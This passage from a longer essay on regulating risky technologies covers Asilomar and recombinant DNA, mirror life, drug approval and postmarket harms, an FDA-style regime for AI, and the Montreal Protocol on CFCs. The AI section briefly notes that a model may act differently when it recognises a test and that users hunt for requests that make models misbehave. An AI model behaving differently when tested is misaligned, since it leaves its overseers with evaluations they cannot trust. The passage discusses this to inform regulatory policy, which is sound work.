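The best-known safety experiment tested Pollack's worry that gut bacteria might spread a tumour virus. NIH researchers chose polyoma because it was the most infectious tumour virus known for hamsters. If it could not cause disease from inside a bacterium, other tumour viruses probably could not either.

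They first needed to know what the viral DNA could do by itself. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus particles at infecting mice. The average infective dose was still small, at a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of a microgram, or very roughly 20 million to 200 million copies of the virus's DNA. Animals that ate far larger amounts did not become infected.

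The researchers then put polyoma DNA into *E. coli* and exposed animals to the bacteria. None developed tumours, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report to Congress. However, some combinations of plasmid and viral DNA caused infections when they were outside the bacteria. This suggests that joining the virus to a plasmid had not always disabled it, and that the animals were protected because the bacteria contained it.

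Most specialists accepted the result. Others argued that polyoma might be a special case, and at one meeting of the NIH committee somebody proposed repeating the work with several more viruses. Testing more viruses could not have settled the matter completely, because although experiments can show that an organism causes a disease, they can never show that recombinant DNA will cause none, so somebody has to decide how much doubt to accept.

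Other evidence also suggested that the work was safe. Most experiments used K-12, a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*. In June 1977, 45 experts in infectious disease and microbiology concluded that K-12 does not flourish in the human gut, and that it did not become harmful even when researchers gave it genes known to help other bacteria cause disease. Biologists also discovered that animal genes are built differently from bacterial ones, so a bacterium is unlikely to switch one on by accident. They learned this partly by using recombinant DNA, so a long, complete halt would have delayed the discovery of one of the main reasons for thinking the work safe.

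When scientists could not run an experiment, they calculated an upper limit, much as the Los Alamos physicists had for burning nitrogen. Newspapers had suggested that escaped bacteria carrying the human insulin gene might settle in people's intestines and upset their hormones. At a 1980 workshop, scientists assumed that these bacteria had replaced all the *E. coli* in a person's gut, devoted 30 per cent of their protein production to a precursor of insulin, and passed every molecule of it into the blood. That would add 0.6 units of insulin a day to the 25 to 30 that a healthy body makes, or about 2 per cent.

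The same method produced a less reassuring result for interferon, a protein that doctors were then trying against cancer. The hypothetical gut bacteria could release about 70 micrograms, the maximum daily dose used in treatment, and nobody knew what long exposure would do. Worst-case calculations are useful partly because they can reveal possible hazards like this one.

### How the rules came down

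The NIH began to loosen its rules within three years. Judith Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, gives the sequence:

- In December 1978 the agency lowered the containment required for most experiments, exempted some entirely, and set up a procedure for further changes.
- In January 1980 it relaxed the rules for many experiments with K-12, which about 80 per cent of all studies used.
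- In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12.
- In April 1982 it simplified what remained. The committee had considered making the guidelines voluntary, but voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

After 1978, anyone could propose a change to the NIH guidelines. The NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before the committee discussed it at a public meeting. Talbot reports that the NIH revised the guidelines roughly every three months. The committee grew from 14 scientists to 25 members, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, public health or similar subjects.

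The Asilomar organisers had asked for this adjustment, but the research came late. The committee's 1974 charter had stressed the need to assess the risks, but the NIH did not publish a formal risk-assessment programme until 1979, after the first big relaxation. Until then it relied on conferences, a few contracts and experiments designed for other purposes.

### Whether the danger was ever there

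Fifty years later, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the process "a remarkable success story", but also think the fears of dangerous new microbes were "greatly overstated". Both can be true, because the scientists of 1974 had to act on what they knew then, and the pause delayed research fairly little. It covered a limited set of experiments for seven months, and by the early 1980s bacteria were making human insulin, growth hormone and interferon.

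In 1983, Talbot wrote that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. That is strong evidence about ordinary genes in E. coli K-12, but much weaker evidence about the experiments people feared most, because the rules had prohibited many of them. The Office of Technology Assessment had noted in 1981 that nearly all the safety evidence concerned a single kind of bacterium.

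Still, the scientists could probably have learned some of this sooner. The Asilomar organisers admitted that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and that molecular biologists did not usually study such questions. Experts in gut infections did study them, and if more of them had worked on the problem in 1974, the first rules might have been milder. A moratorium is a good time to bring in researchers from a neighbouring field, but much of that work came only after the rules were in force.

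### What Asilomar left out

A harsher view is that the meeting mostly protected science from outside control. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened it by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and biological weapons. He still considered weapons important, and Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, quotes him calling the technique possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare".

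One working group had asked for a treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose. Berg and Baltimore kept the request out of the final statement, and Baltimore said that some participants saw the matter as a philosophical question about free inquiry. As a compromise, the statement included a sentence about experiments that nobody should do with "the type of containment available today". This wording treated the problem as one of accidents. The Soviet Union had already begun FERMENT, a secret weapons programme that used recombinant DNA.

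A stronger statement would probably not have stopped FERMENT. The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after Asilomar, and continued the program anyway. In 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a ban on weapons work to its guidelines because the convention already covered it. But the convention has no verification system, and the guidelines did not apply in the Soviet Union. Scientists had dealt with the risk they could control in their own laboratories and left the risk of weapons to governments, which failed to control it.

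Money was the other awkward subject. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in the names of Cohen and Boyer. Berg knew about the application, but most of the scientists at Asilomar did not. He worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. Cohen later defended the patent as a safety measure, because Stanford meant to require licensed companies to follow the NIH rules. Yi doubts that this worked, and notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene.

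The evidence that Asilomar prevented legislation is mixed. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, the only serious attempt to bind private companies nationally, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Cohen campaigned against legislation, and working guidelines must have made it seem less urgent. But Talbot attributes the bills' failure to disagreement over what they should contain.

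Local politicians who intervened caused little of the damage that scientists had feared. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to the higher-risk work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the question. The board's members, who included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, knew nothing about the subject when they began and heard more than 75 hours of testimony. They let the research proceed under the NIH rules with a few additions. The Boston area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local regulation helped the industry operate there.

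### The mirror life warning

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. Chemists can already make some reversed molecules, which interest drug developers because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of reversed molecules throughout.

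In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them, including Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells. The group thought building one was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments. They still recommended that nobody try to build one unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they asked funders to announce that they would not pay for such work.

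Their argument starts from the fact that living things recognise one another largely by molecular shape. Immune systems detect bacteria with molecules that fit parts of them, and break bacterial proteins into pieces to mount a full response. Reversed molecules might not fit, and enzymes have trouble cutting them. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply in people, animals and plants much more freely than an ordinary one. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not reproduce in it, and other predators might not digest it properly. Doctors might find drugs for human patients, but nobody could treat whole populations of wild animals and plants.

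The danger is uncertain. A mirror bacterium might grow slowly or starve, because much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it, and some immune defences do not depend on handedness. The 38 scientists considered these points and answered that starvation is not a reliable safeguard, because some nutrients have no handedness. The disagreement is mostly about how well such an organism would do in the wild, which could be tested conclusively only by making one.

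Researchers can still learn a lot without taking that step, because reversed proteins and other fragments cannot reproduce. They can expose immune cells to these fragments and see whether the cells respond. In 1974 biologists feared some unknown effect of adding one gene to a familiar bacterium, and had no theory that predicted harm. The case against mirror life follows from the reversed structure that all of its molecules would share, so there is more basis for evaluating it in advance. A mistake would also be far harder to correct, and the possible harm is so large that this favours not building mirror life at all unless the benefits are enormous.

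The benefits of mirror life look modest, because most of the proposed medical uses need only reversed molecules, which chemists can make without living mirror cells. The recommendation resembles the strong precautionary principle and may amount to a ban, but a ban would give up little because mirror cells have few uses of their own.

### The response since 2024

Mirror life came up at a conference at Asilomar in February 2025, held for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting there on recombinant DNA. Scientists met to discuss mirror life at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June and again in Manchester in September. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating it. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among the dangers it considered in setting its Doomsday Clock, and noted that the international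 community still had no plan to deal with it.

The harder argument has been over research that stops short of a living cell. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" did not call for an end to work on reversed molecules, and Michael Kay of the University of Utah, who co-wrote it, develops drugs from them. But better tools for making large reversed molecules would bring a mirror cell closer as well as help drug developers. Some chemists think the danger is too remote to justify restricting such tools. A rule that forbids only the finished organism would leave their work alone, but it would take effect after most of the obstacles had gone. A rule that applied earlier would be safer but would certainly block some useful medicine. Unlike the NIH committee in the late 1970s, regulators could not start with a strict rule and expect ordinary experience with the organism to show whether it was too strict.

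### Why biologists could stop

Szilard failed to arrange a pact among physicists in 1939, although he too had only a few laboratories to persuade. Berg had several advantages. The people best able to do the experiments sat on his committee or knew its members. Many depended on the same funder, which could later make compliance a condition of their grants. The letter was public, so anyone who broke the moratorium risked their reputation. There was no war to make scientists suspect that a silent rival was building a weapon. They also gave up very little, and only for a short time, with a meeting already planned to discuss when to resume.

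Commercial interest in recombinant DNA was already growing, and a moratorium in 1980 would have had to bind companies that the NIH did not fund. Mirror life is at an earlier stage. Few groups have the skills, progress is slow and expensive, public agencies have paid for much of the work, and no company depends on a mirror organism for its income. Those conditions may not last, because biologists are also trying, for unrelated reasons, to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. If they succeed, many more laboratories will be able to attempt a mirror-image version.

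## Drug trials and the harms found after approval

Drug regulators generally let chemists make a new substance and then control how many people take it, so that a hidden danger is likely to harm a few volunteers before it can reach millions of patients. This staged exposure suits drugs because nobody can calculate a drug's effects from its chemical formula. It finds common side effects well but often misses ones that are rare or slow to appear, so regulators have to keep watching for harm after approval.

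### The steps to approval

A company first tests a drug on cells and animals. In the United States, it must then ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to give the drug to people. The application includes the animal results, details of manufacturing and a plan for the trials. The agency has 30 days to review it and can block a trial that would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, though FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes such holds as rare. The guide gives these typical numbers for what follows:

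| Stage | People who take the drug | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100, often healthy | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Learn more about side effects and look for signs of benefit | About 33% |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients | Show whether the drug works, and find less common side effects | 25–30% |
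| Phase IV, after approval | Several thousand in trials, besides ordinary patients | Find rare and long-term effects | |

On these figures, 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases before approval. More than three quarters drop out before phase III, after at most a few hundred people have taken them. MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* puts the three phases at about seven years in total, followed by six months to a year of government review.

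### The elixir of 1937

The United States built this system in response to two disasters. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, because the law did not require it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys, and a few animal tests would also have revealed the danger.

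Inspectors and local officials recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons that the company had distributed, and those 6 gallons caused the deaths. The government could seize the rest only because the word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the product contained no alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the company would have broken no law.

A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck in Congress for five years. The deaths led Congress to pass it, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. Companies now had to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug, but they could go ahead unless the agency objected within 60 days.

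### Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier. As a student in 1937, Kelsey had worked on the team that identified the poison in Massengill's elixir. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, she found anecdotes in the application where she expected clinical data. She rejected it as incomplete and did the same with three resubmissions.

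In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage while taking thalidomide. This led her to ask Merrell for proof that the drug would not harm a fetus. She told the company that "the burden of proof that the drug is safe" lay with the applicant. Later that year, doctors in Europe and Australia linked thalidomide to a rise in babies born with missing or malformed limbs, and Merrell eventually withdrew its application.

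UChicago Medicine puts the number of affected births worldwide at roughly 8,000, and Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* at more than 10,000. The FDA identified 17 cases in the United States.

Kelsey did not have to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, because missing evidence was a sufficient legal reason to refuse approval. New evidence emerged during the delay only because patients in more than 20 other countries were already taking the drug. If every country had waited, finding the harm would have required better tests. Tests on pregnant rats might have missed it, because rats are much less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or humans.

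Ten of the 17 American cases came from pills that Merrell had given to 1,267 doctors for what it called an investigational trial. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), doctors were told they "need not bother much about keeping records". Kelsey could refuse to approve the drug, but handing out these pills did not require approval.

The amendments of October 1962 and the regulations that followed closed this gap. The FDA now controlled trials on people as well as sales, and patients in trials had to give informed consent. A company could no longer start selling a drug just because the agency had not objected. Besides showing that the drug was safe, it had to show through well-controlled studies that the drug worked.

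### What trials cannot see

Suppose that a drug causes some unusual harm in a fraction p of the people who take it. The chance that none of n patients in a trial suffers this harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing nothing, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, the left side is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, and so

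p ≈ 3/n.

If no patient in a trial suffers a particular harm, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of that harm is about three divided by the number of patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. It works for groups of more than 30 patients.

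The table applies it to four groups. The first two group sizes come from *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026), which counted the people studied before the European Union approved each of 498 new medicines between 2011 and 2023.

| People studied | Highest rate consistent with seeing no cases | Chance of seeing at least one case if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
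|---|---|---|
| 333 (median for drugs for rare diseases) | About 1 in 110 | 3% |
| 1,787 (median for other drugs) | About 1 in 600 | 16% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

If 5 million people take a drug after approval and it seriously harms 1 in 10,000, about 500 of them will be harmed. A typical set of trials would probably have shown no cases. Bouwman and colleagues found that the median number of people in trials of each new medicine fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards, which makes rare harms even harder to detect before approval.

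The formula assumes that doctors would recognise the harm as soon as they saw it, which is reasonable for a rare and distinctive injury but not for a slight increase in a common illness. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. In a 2007 analysis of many trials, about 36 in 10,000 patients who did not take the drug had heart attacks, and taking it seemed to raise the odds by 43 per cent. That is about 15 extra heart attacks per 10,000 patients, or 1 in 650. A trial of 2,000 people would probably reveal a distinctive injury that occurred at that rate, but researchers would need about 60,000 people, half of them taking the drug, to detect the extra heart attacks reliably.

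Harms that develop slowly are even easier to miss. For drugs that people take for years, international guidelines recommend studying at least 1,000 people, but only 100 of them for a full year. By the same formula, a harm that appears only after a year could affect up to 3 per cent of patients without showing up in those 100. The formula also applies only to people like those in the trial. Testing thalidomide on any number of men, for example, would not have revealed its effects on a fetus.

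### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx shows how long a drug's harm can go unnoticed when the harm is a common illness. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 as a treatment for arthritis that was gentler on the stomach than older drugs. In 2000 its maker, Merck, published VIGOR, a trial that compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. About 0.4 per cent of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does. The trial could not show whether this was true because it had no placebo group.

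A trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Among nearly 2,600 people, 46 of those taking Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 26 of those taking a placebo. The difference appeared only after about 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. This estimate is rough because they extrapolated it from a smaller population.

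Merck and the FDA therefore had a strong warning four years before the withdrawal. Parson's point about fisheries applies here too, since Merck, with billions of dollars in sales, had every reason to prefer the more hopeful explanation. A placebo-controlled trial of the drug's effects on the heart, begun in 2000, might have settled the question much sooner.

### How often regulators act after approval

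Vioxx was an extreme case, but regulators often learn of important safety risks after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017 the agency had taken safety action on 71 of them (32 per cent). It issued 61 new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label) and 59 other safety announcements, but only 3 drugs left the market for safety reasons. The first action on an affected drug typically came 4.2 years after approval.

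In most cases the FDA kept the drug available and told doctors how to use it more safely, so these numbers do not show that a third of the approvals were mistakes. The safety advice could still prevent much of the future harm, but it could not help the people harmed in the first four years.

In a larger study of more recent drugs, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues examined 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 and found later safety actions for 130, or 23 per cent. They wanted to know whether a 2007 law that strengthened the FDA's surveillance powers had made a difference. The share of drugs with an action in their first five years was 21 per cent before the law took effect and 14 per cent afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the drugs with an action in that time, the median time from approval to action fell from 3.1 years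 to 1.8. Better surveillance should have this effect, but other changes over the same period might also explain it.

Surveillance can miss the same kind of harm that the trials miss. Doctors may report an unusual liver failure in a patient on a new drug, but they are unlikely to suspect the drug when an elderly patient has a heart attack. Regulators now also search large sets of health records for illnesses that are more common among a drug's users.

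### The cost of delay

Patients may die while they wait for a drug, and few of them ever know that it could have saved them. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used the harm from such delays to argue against the 1962 amendments. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman estimated that patients lost much more from missing and late drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones.

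Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries, so the amendments could explain only part of the decline. Many of the drugs that never reached the market may also have had little value. When the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it found about 1,000 of them ineffective.

A change in 1992 provides better evidence on delay. Companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Peltzman seems to have been right that delay does great harm. But the FDA sped up reviews mostly by adding staff, so the result does not show that it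 should have asked for less evidence.

Downing and colleagues' results also suggest that a quick review is not dangerous in itself. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many later safety events as others, perhaps because their evidence was clearer. Events were nearly twice as frequent among drugs approved just before a review deadline, and more than twice as frequent among drugs given accelerated approval, which relies on early signs of benefit such as a shrinking tumour.

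The amount of evidence worth waiting for depends on what the drug does. Suppose a million people a year would take a drug that kills 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100 people. If it also saves 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 people, then delaying approval for a year to look for the rare harm would lead to 900 more deaths on balance. If it only relieves headaches that aspirin would cure, nobody should take it.

Regulators already reason this way about cancer. Bouwman and colleagues found that companies had tested cancer drugs on a median of 588 people before approval, compared with 1,507 for other drugs. Smaller trials leave more harms to be discovered after approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found that 36 of 52 such drugs were later subject to safety actions. It counted milder label warnings that the other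 two studies left out, so its figure is not comparable with theirs.

Some specialists would make this trade-off explicit through "adaptive licensing", in which a regulator approves a drug on less evidence but lets it stay on the market only if further studies go well. Its success depends on regulators enforcing the requirement for those studies. Duijnhoven and colleagues note that American companies were often slow to start or finish the studies required of them after approval.

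### A drug agency for AI

Several people have proposed regulating AI models like drugs. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on regulating frontier AI, recommends seriously considering a system in which developers need approval. In May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that future models might be released only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order President Trump signed in June made government review voluntary instead. In October the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, called for an FDA-style approval system, according to Shibu's *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026).

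AI regulation could easily adopt the burden of proof used for drugs, which falls on the developer. A developer knows more about its model than any regulator, and Kelsey's experience suggests that officials need the power to refuse approval when evidence is missing, without having to prove harm. But the developer must be able to produce the evidence the regulator asks for. Drug companies can do this by running a trial of an agreed design, while nobody has an equally reliable test for every danger of a general-purpose model.

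AI developers can also release a model in stages, as drug trials do, offering it to a few hundred users, then to thousands, and watching what happens. A British commission has recommended something similar for medical AI. Mills (2026), in *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan*, compares it to a learner driver's provisional licence. Makers would have to prove that a device is safe in real use before getting full approval, and monitoring would continue afterwards because an AI system's behaviour may change.

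A developer can also withdraw a model much faster than inspectors could collect bottles of elixir, if the model runs on the developer's own computers. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it cannot get them back.

Developers can cheaply test a model a million times, far more than the number of patients in a drug trial. If no test fails, the 3/n formula puts the failure rate below about 3 in a million, but only if the tests resemble real use. Some users will search for the one request that makes a model misbehave, whereas patients do not look for a dose that will make a drug fail. A model may also act differently if it recognises a test, which a drug cannot do. A harmful pill injures the volunteer who swallows it, but a model in a small trial might harm people who never took part, for example by helping one user attack a computer network.

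The biggest difference between drugs and AI models is that a drug does nothing while a company is making it, so regulators can wait until just before the first human dose to require permission. An AI model with access to computers can act during training or testing, and its developer may use it inside the company for months before releasing it. A rule that required approval only for release would leave a gap like the one in American drug law before 1962, when Merrell could send thalidomide to more than a thousand doctors without anyone's permission. To match the later drug rules, a regulator would have to require permission before internal deployment, or before the training run if the model could do harm during training.

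## Chlorofluorocarbons and late regulation that worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, damaged the ozone layer in the stratosphere, and only after millions of people had used them for years. A drug trial may find a harm because the harm falls on the people who take the drug, but CFCs hardly affected the people who used them. Governments agreed to limit CFCs worldwide in 1987, more than half a century after they went on sale. Production has since almost ended, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

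### A safe refrigerant

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three are poisonous, and leaks killed people. In 1928 General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked the engineer Thomas Midgley to find a safer refrigerant. Midgley and the chemist Albert Henne settled on the gas now known as CFC-12.

Midgley and his colleagues made a small amount of CFC-12 and exposed a guinea pig to it, with no ill effect. When they repeated the test with a new batch, the animal died. Midgley later explained that they had five bottles of one ingredient and that four were contaminated, so the reaction also produced phosgene, a poison gas. By chance, they had opened the good bottle first. Midgley thought they would have given up if they had started with any of the others. A false alarm therefore almost stopped CFC-12, for a reason unrelated to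 ozone.

The US Bureau of Mines then exposed dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs to air containing 20 per cent CFC-12 for hours a day over several weeks, and found little lasting effect. In April 1930 Midgley demonstrated the gas to the American Chemical Society by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it, which showed that it was neither very toxic nor flammable. Companies later used CFCs in spray cans, insulating foam and solvents for cleaning electronics.

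These tests gave correct results about poisoning and fire, but no test available in 1930 could have revealed the damage to ozone, because the relevant chemistry was unknown. The first theory of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone appeared that year, and it involved only oxygen. No one could measure CFCs in the open air until James Lovelock invented a sufficiently sensitive detector in the 1950s. On a voyage towards Antarctica in 1971 and 1972, he found CFC-11 in the air all along the route. He and two colleagues wrote in 1973 that such traces posed "no conceivable hazard".

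### The warning of 1974

Lovelock's measurements made Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wonder where the gases eventually went. Rowland and Mario Molina published the answer in *Nature* in June 1974. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they last for decades and drift upwards. In the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms (Cl), which attack ozone (O₃):

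Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can then attack another ozone molecule. One atom can destroy about 100,000 of them before it ends up in a harmless compound. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts, so with less ozone, more of that light would reach people on the ground. CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they barely react with other substances, and for the same reason they lasted long enough to reach the stratosphere.

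Companies were then making about 0.8 million tonnes a year of the two main CFCs. The largest producer, DuPont, said the theory was unproven but promised to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed a danger to health. The industry paid for research and argued that regulation should wait for the results. Many American consumers stopped buying CFC sprays anyway, and in 1978 the US government banned most of them. Spray cans were the easiest use to give up, because cheap alternatives such as hydrocarbons and pump sprays already existed.

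Production of the two gases fell to about 0.6 million tonnes by 1982, then rose again as other uses grew. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the world's ozone. It lowered this estimate to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984, as chemists revised the reaction rates. By then, DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes.

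### The ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third in the Antarctic spring. None of the models had predicted this. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but the processing software flagged them as probable errors, and the scientists responsible were still checking them when Farman's paper appeared.

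The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. During the polar winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air over Antarctica, and thin clouds form in it. Reactions on these clouds convert chlorine from harmless compounds into reactive forms, which destroy ozone quickly when sunlight returns in spring. Molina and Rowland had been right about the danger but had missed where it would first become severe, and the best estimate of 1984 was badly misleading.

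### The Montreal Protocol

Governments had signed a framework agreement in Vienna two months before Farman's paper, but it set no limits. They signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while researchers were still flying aircraft into the ozone hole to establish its cause. The protocol's first version was too weak, so members tightened it repeatedly.

| Agreement | Limit on CFCs in industrial countries | Other main changes |
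|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level by 1999 | Freeze on halons, a related group of fire-fighting chemicals |
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | A fund to pay for changes in developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Limits on HCFCs, the first substitutes, which do less damage to ozone |
| Kigali, 2016 | Already phased out | Gradual cuts in HFCs, later substitutes that spare ozone but warm the climate |

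Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs. World consumption fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 70,000 in 2004, and is now close to zero apart from exempted uses. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, says that 99.5 per cent of all ozone-depleting substances have been phased out.

The latest full UN assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration [NOAA], 2022), projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in most of the rest of the world. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026. In December 2026, *NASA Confirms* (Cassella, 2026) gave a slightly later date for the recovery of the Antarctic hole, the 2070s.

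The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex. If the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000, the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger. Because the weather changes the hole so much from year to year, in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern across seasons and altitudes that only falling levels of these chemicals should produce, and found it.

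### Why control came late and still worked

The treaty applied to an industry with few producers. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a handful of other chemical companies made most of the rest. Governments could measure production at the factories without inspecting every refrigerator.

These companies could also sell the substitutes. The substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so DuPont said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A worldwide limit also meant that competitors abroad could not undercut a company that switched. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Eleven days later, an international panel reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere as well, and before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would stop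 making CFCs.

Countries had reasons to join the treaty and stay in it. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell to them either, so a country outside the treaty risked losing its supplies and its customers. Developing countries received money from the treaty's fund. Members still pay into it, and in November 2026 they agreed on a budget of $695 million for the next three years, about half of it left over from earlier contributions.

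Self-interest helped too. A US government analysis estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the country trillions of dollars in benefits through 2075 and cost it tens of billions, so the cuts were worthwhile even if other countries did less. The nuclear powers also accepted limits late, but each feared that restraint would leave it vulnerable to a rival, whereas making refrigerants in secret gave no country a military advantage.

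Lastly, the harm recedes once emissions stop. New ozone forms all the time, so the layer repairs itself as the chlorine declines. In the terms of the earlier worked example, correctability was fairly high, although it was well below 1 because the gases last so long. CFC-12 has an atmospheric lifetime of more than 100 years. With a lifetime of exactly 100 years, the share of the gas still in the air after 50 years is

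e⁻⁵⁰ᐟ¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61,

so most of what escaped in 1987 will still be there in 2037.

### The damage that remained

Between the 1974 warning and the 1987 treaty, companies made roughly 9 million tonnes of the two main CFCs, probably more than in all previous years combined. Earlier action on uses other than spray cans would have prevented part of the damage.

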